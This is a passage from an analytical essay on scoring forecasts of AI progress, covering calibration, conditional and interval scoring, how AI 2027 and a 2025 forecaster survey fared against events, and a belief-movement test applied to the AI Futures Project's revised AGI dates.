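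He also wrote that if the fast path held through June 2026, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, with a median at the start of 2031. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But the fast path was his own reconstruction, made by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length, and Anthropic never agreed to it.

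### Why one event cannot show calibration

A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time. A single event produces only one hit or miss, and either result is consistent with good calibration. Redwood Research applies this to Anthropic, arguing that if the company meant its prediction was 50% likely to come true, a miss by itself shouldn't change our opinion of the company very much, though Anthropic should still admit the miss.

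Even ten events give limited evidence about a forecaster's calibration. With ten independent questions, a calibrated forecaster has only a 3% chance of catching five or fewer outcomes in their 80% intervals, so that result would be strong evidence of poor calibration. But an overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals catch only half of all outcomes on average has a 38% chance of catching six or more, which would look acceptable.

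For this reason statisticians usually compare forecasters by their average score over many cases, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes. An intelligence explosion provides only one case. The milestones around it add fewer independent cases than their number suggests, because AC, SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI all depend on the same progress. A forecaster who is too early on AC will probably be too early on all three, so counting three separate misses would exaggerate the error. Forecasters can also answer many smaller questions about benchmarks or revenue, which would show whether they are habitually overconfident, but not whether they are right about the explosion.

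### When the condition fails

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If one happens, scorers usually void the forecast, so it doesn't affect the forecaster's score. Someone then has to decide what "substantial" means, and a forecaster whose prediction has just failed will be tempted to count a two-week pause. A workable definition might be that at least two of the three leading companies stop training new frontier models for at least three months.

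A forecaster who also gives a probability for the condition can be scored even if the condition isn't met. Suppose they give an 80% chance of no slowdown and, if there is none, a 60% chance of SAR in 2027. The logarithmic scores for the two claims can be added together.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, SAR arrives in 2027 | ln 0.8 + ln 0.6 = −0.73 |
| No slowdown, SAR does not arrive in 2027 | ln 0.8 + ln 0.4 = −1.14 |
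| Slowdown | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

Every outcome now has a score, and the forecaster has to take the politics as seriously as the technology.

If a slowdown begins partway through the year, the months before it can still be scored by treating the slowdown date like any other censoring date. For example, if the forecaster spread the 60% evenly over 2027 and companies slow down at the end of September without SAR, the forecast had put 45% on the nine months that passed at full speed. The score for that period is ln 0.55, or −0.60.

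Voiding forecasts when a slowdown occurs is fair only if the slowdown had nothing to do with how close SAR was, and the two may well be related. In the earlier example, where fast progress tends to provoke a slowdown, SAR would arrive before 2028 in 50% of cases at full speed, but in only 35% of the cases where no slowdown happens. Someone who gave the correct full-speed forecast would therefore look overconfident in the cases that could be scored, because voiding would remove the cases in which they were most nearly right.

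### Safe intervals that say little

The usual goal, according to *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022), is for intervals to be as narrow as possible while still containing the stated share of outcomes. Width matters because a forecaster can almost guarantee that an interval contains the true date by stretching it from next year to the year 3000. A forecaster can even fake perfect calibration for 80% intervals, without giving any useful information, by answering four questions out of five with an interval of a thousand years and the fifth with an interval of one second. About 80% of those intervals will contain the true date.

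The interval score serves that goal by penalising width, but narrow intervals don't automatically score better. If the wide forecaster's beliefs in the earlier example are right, the 2027–2050 interval has the better average score, 33.5 against about 110 for 2027–2029. If the narrow forecaster's beliefs are right, the 2027–2029 interval does better, averaging 12.5 against 23.5. Each forecaster can therefore expect the best score from stating the interval they believe in, and a worse one from widening it to be safe.

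Ord's interval for transformative AI, from 3 to 100 years away, incurs a penalty of 97 points if the milestone arrives anywhere inside it. That penalty is large, but the interval is honest if he really is that unsure. The interval also omits what a planner most needs, which is how likely the milestone is in the next few years. Two people could give that same interval but put the chance of arrival within five years at 12% and 40%, and they would receive the same interval score. A forecaster who thinks a wide interval is right can still be informative by publishing a probability for each of the next few years. These probabilities are also the part of the forecast that can be scored soonest.

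## How forecasts made so far have fared

No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can score a forecast of its date yet. But many forecasters also predicted what AI would do before then, and some of those predictions have already turned out right or wrong.

### *AI 2027* on the year 2025

The AI Futures Project put many figures into *AI 2027* so that people could check the story against events. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and his colleagues graded 15 of these figures. For each one they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast.

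The story's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, was a clear miss. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the story's leading company had reached that valuation in June. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

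It is hard to say what the project predicted for time horizons, because a graph it published contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. To keep these from dominating, Lifland and his colleagues averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

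A pace can be turned into a date:

date = publication + (months until the event in the story / pace)

The story's takeoff begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff begins in December 2027. At 84%, they become 25, and it begins in May 2027, so the choice of average alone moves the date by seven months. The project then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

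In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, because the project had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. However, it had also dropped some predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well.

The story's descriptions of events were more accurate than its numbers in the first round. It described AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable and struggling to gain wide adoption, which seems right. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project now thinks the lead was two months at most. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI projects and the leading American company secures itself against criminal hackers. The project found no sign of the merger and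 doubted that the company was that secure.

These grades are the forecasters' own, but they do not look generous. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put reality only about a month behind the story at the end of September 2025. It credited the story with every event predicted for August, but that kind of check doesn't show when a number moved in the right direction by less than predicted.

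### Five months behind and five months ahead

At 75% of the story's pace, events covered about 14 months of the story in the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026, so they were about five months behind. But in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story.

The 75% is an average over many measures and the whole period since publication, while the acceleration is one measure of current speed. Progress that started slowly can still be behind the forecast overall even if it is now faster than forecast.

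The contrast is still surprising, because AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures on which the story scored worst, with a grade of 17%. In a reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the grade was so low mainly because the AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. When the project published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet reported that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. If the story had AI's contribution rising from 1.2 to 1.4, for example, and it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the increase would be as large as predicted but would count as no progress when measured from the story's starting point.

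The two estimates also measure different things. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while the November estimate of 1.7 covers all AI progress. If software provides half of that progress, the story's 1.9 corresponds to 1.45 overall, which is lower than the November estimate.

Task lengths seem to have fallen well behind the forecast. The project's central trajectory had an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the one work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is a 50% horizon, one more doubling by late December would bring it to 80 hours. The 80% horizon would be four to six times shorter, at 13 to 20 hours. That would be about three doublings short of the forecast, or 9 to 11 months at the current rate.

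Results on real work look even worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to its September report, estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. The first figure was 23% in March, so progress has been quick, but agents are still far below the level in the story. Naam treats this gap as the main evidence against such forecasts.

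AI may be contributing more to research at a given level of ability than the AI Futures Project expected, since an assistant can be useful without working alone for weeks. The acceleration estimate could also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. If software again provides half of the progress, software research goes about 1.5 times as fast, a speed the story reached in early 2026. Actual acceleration would then be about nine months behind the story too. Both the size and the direction of the gap vary across METR's range.

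### What other forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a larger test, a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who expected powerful AI soon.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
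| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

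(Where the table gives a range for the starting level, OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, around the time people were answering.)

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents expected, would have given a forecast of only $19 billion, which was still too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made similar errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue, which is the opposite of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

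Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

Earlier forecasters greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, participants predicted AI's results by 2025 on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave a probability of about 25% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters gave about 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, experts gave about 9% and superforecasters about 2%. According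 to the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he "(and the crowd) badly underestimated progress" on two of those benchmarks. The institute's current panel still seems to underestimate progress.

Forecasts that AI would reach human level within about a year have fared badly. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a grade of mostly false to Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. It gives a grade of false to a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, and to an offer to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of that year.

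### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from August 2021 that forecast AI developments year by year. The AI Futures Project credits it with foreseeing $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports, over a year before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI-written propaganda he expected did not arrive.

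Two of these three errors were dates that were too late, so he wasn't simply predicting that everything would happen quickly. The record is impressive for such an early forecast, but people remember the post because it turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and someone was likely to do well partly by luck. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it contains predictions he made after becoming known for the post. So far it has done well, but not as well as the earlier forecast.

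The post also stops before the event in question. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2029, so checking the post's predictions for the years up to 2026 cannot show whether that median was right.

### From benchmarks to the date

The 2025 survey gives the most direct evidence on whether forecasters who predict benchmarks well should be trusted about dates. Respondents also said when they expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected them by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally well. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

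As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Lifland and Ege Erdil differ mostly in this way, and their dates were more than a decade apart. If both expect a score of 80% and the score is 80%, the result doesn't show which of them is right about the date.

Even when the two views lead to different predictions, each result may be only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose the early view gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some test this year and the late view gives 50%. If AI passes, the odds in favour of the early view rise by a factor of 1.2. Five such results would multiply the odds by about 2.5 if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because a single better model can pass all five tests.

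A poor forecasting record can be more informative than a good one. Forecasters who gave a 10% chance to the results AI actually achieved probably had the growth rate wrong, and that error carries over directly to their predicted date for an intelligence explosion. This was the main error in Cotra's biological anchors report.

Older predictions of the date did badly. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. The study is weak evidence about recent forecasts, which come with distributions and measurements that few people had before 2012. But one habit it describes, always putting AI twenty years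 away, can be identified without knowing when AI will arrive, because the predicted date predictably moves back by a year every year.

### A test that needs no outcome

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not make revisions that others can predict. If the forecaster expects next month's news to raise the probability on average, they should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The probability can still be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the rarer falls are larger.

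Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They compare two quantities for a series of probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ on the same yes-or-no question:

movement = (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

reduction in uncertainty = p₁(1 − p₁) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Movement is the squared change in a forecast probability p, and reduction is the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. For one revision from p to p′, movement minus reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because the average value of p′ is p. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. People who become very certain with little movement may be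 underreacting or favouring evidence for what they already believe.

Suppose a forecaster gives successive probabilities of 50%, 20%, 30% and 60% that some milestone will arrive by a fixed date. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.19. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.24, so the forecaster has moved nineteen times as much as the reduction of 0.01 would justify.

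A perfectly rational forecaster could easily produce this series. Suppose the probability starts at 50% and the first piece of news is equally likely to move it to 80% or 20%. From 20%, it has a two in three chance of rising to 30% and otherwise falls to zero. From 30%, it is equally likely to go to 60% or zero. At each step, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by their chances, equals the current probability, as it should. The chance of this exact series is ½ × ⅔ × ½, or one in six.

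The equality holds only on average, and a single series can be far from it in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a forecaster who starts at 50%, total movement must exceed about 2.7 before we can reject rationality from one series with 95% confidence. Thirty swings of 30 percentage points each would produce that much movement. A single series of very small revisions can never be enough to reject rationality, even if the forecaster updates too little.

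The test becomes useful when applied to many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and reduction in uncertainty were almost equal once the researchers removed brief price changes that looked like trading noise.

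### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have revised their dates often enough for their forecasts to be tested this way. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Some of the reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's finding that AI slowed developers (Lifland) |
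| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo); early results from the new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

They moved their dates for the Automated Coder earlier again in August. In November they gave a 35 to 65% chance that this kind of AGI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's date is therefore probably back near where it was in April 2025, and Lifland's is years earlier than it was then.

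The formula doesn't work on medians, because it relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1 to determine when a movement is large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no such limit on movement when someone reports only the expected value of an unbounded quantity. Dates have the same problem because they are also unbounded.

We can roughly reconstruct the probabilities Kokotajlo gave to AGI arriving by January 2029. We infer about 55% from his April 2025 median. In early 2026 his distribution gave 28%, by Ord's calculation. We infer about 45% from his April 2026 median and perhaps 75% from the November forecasts. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.06. The movement is larger, but a difference of this size means almost nothing for one question, and three of the four probabilities are guesses.

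Some of the movement in the forecasts may also come from a change in the question. Until August 2026 the forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and the AI Futures Project reports that some had assumed there would be none. Since then the forecasts have explicitly assumed little or no slowdown.

The direction of the revisions is no more conclusive. Counting August and November 2026, Kokotajlo made three revisions to later dates and then three to earlier ones. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 19% chance of six revisions changing direction at most once. Critics could also draw opposite conclusions from the same record. A critic could argue that he overreacted to a slow 2025 and had to reverse, while TheZvi argues that people who moved a lot in November had ignored months of earlier evidence, which would be underreaction.

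Interim verdicts on forecasts can reverse within months. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he suspected the model had unknown faults. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had chosen the later date, since it now looked closer to the truth. Three months later he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027.

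The longer history looks more like a predictable drift. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. According to the scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to 2033 in six years. The passage of time alone should push a median later, so something in the evidence must have outweighed that effect.

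The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters may have been too slow to accept that AI was improving quickly. If so, a forecaster who had noticed the pattern could have moved their date earlier all at once. But forecasters were all reacting to the same few surprises, such as the success of GPT-4, so their revisions together are little more evidence of a pattern than one forecaster's would be. Anyone who expected in April 2025 that dates would keep getting earlier would also have been wrong for the next nine months, when both Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later.
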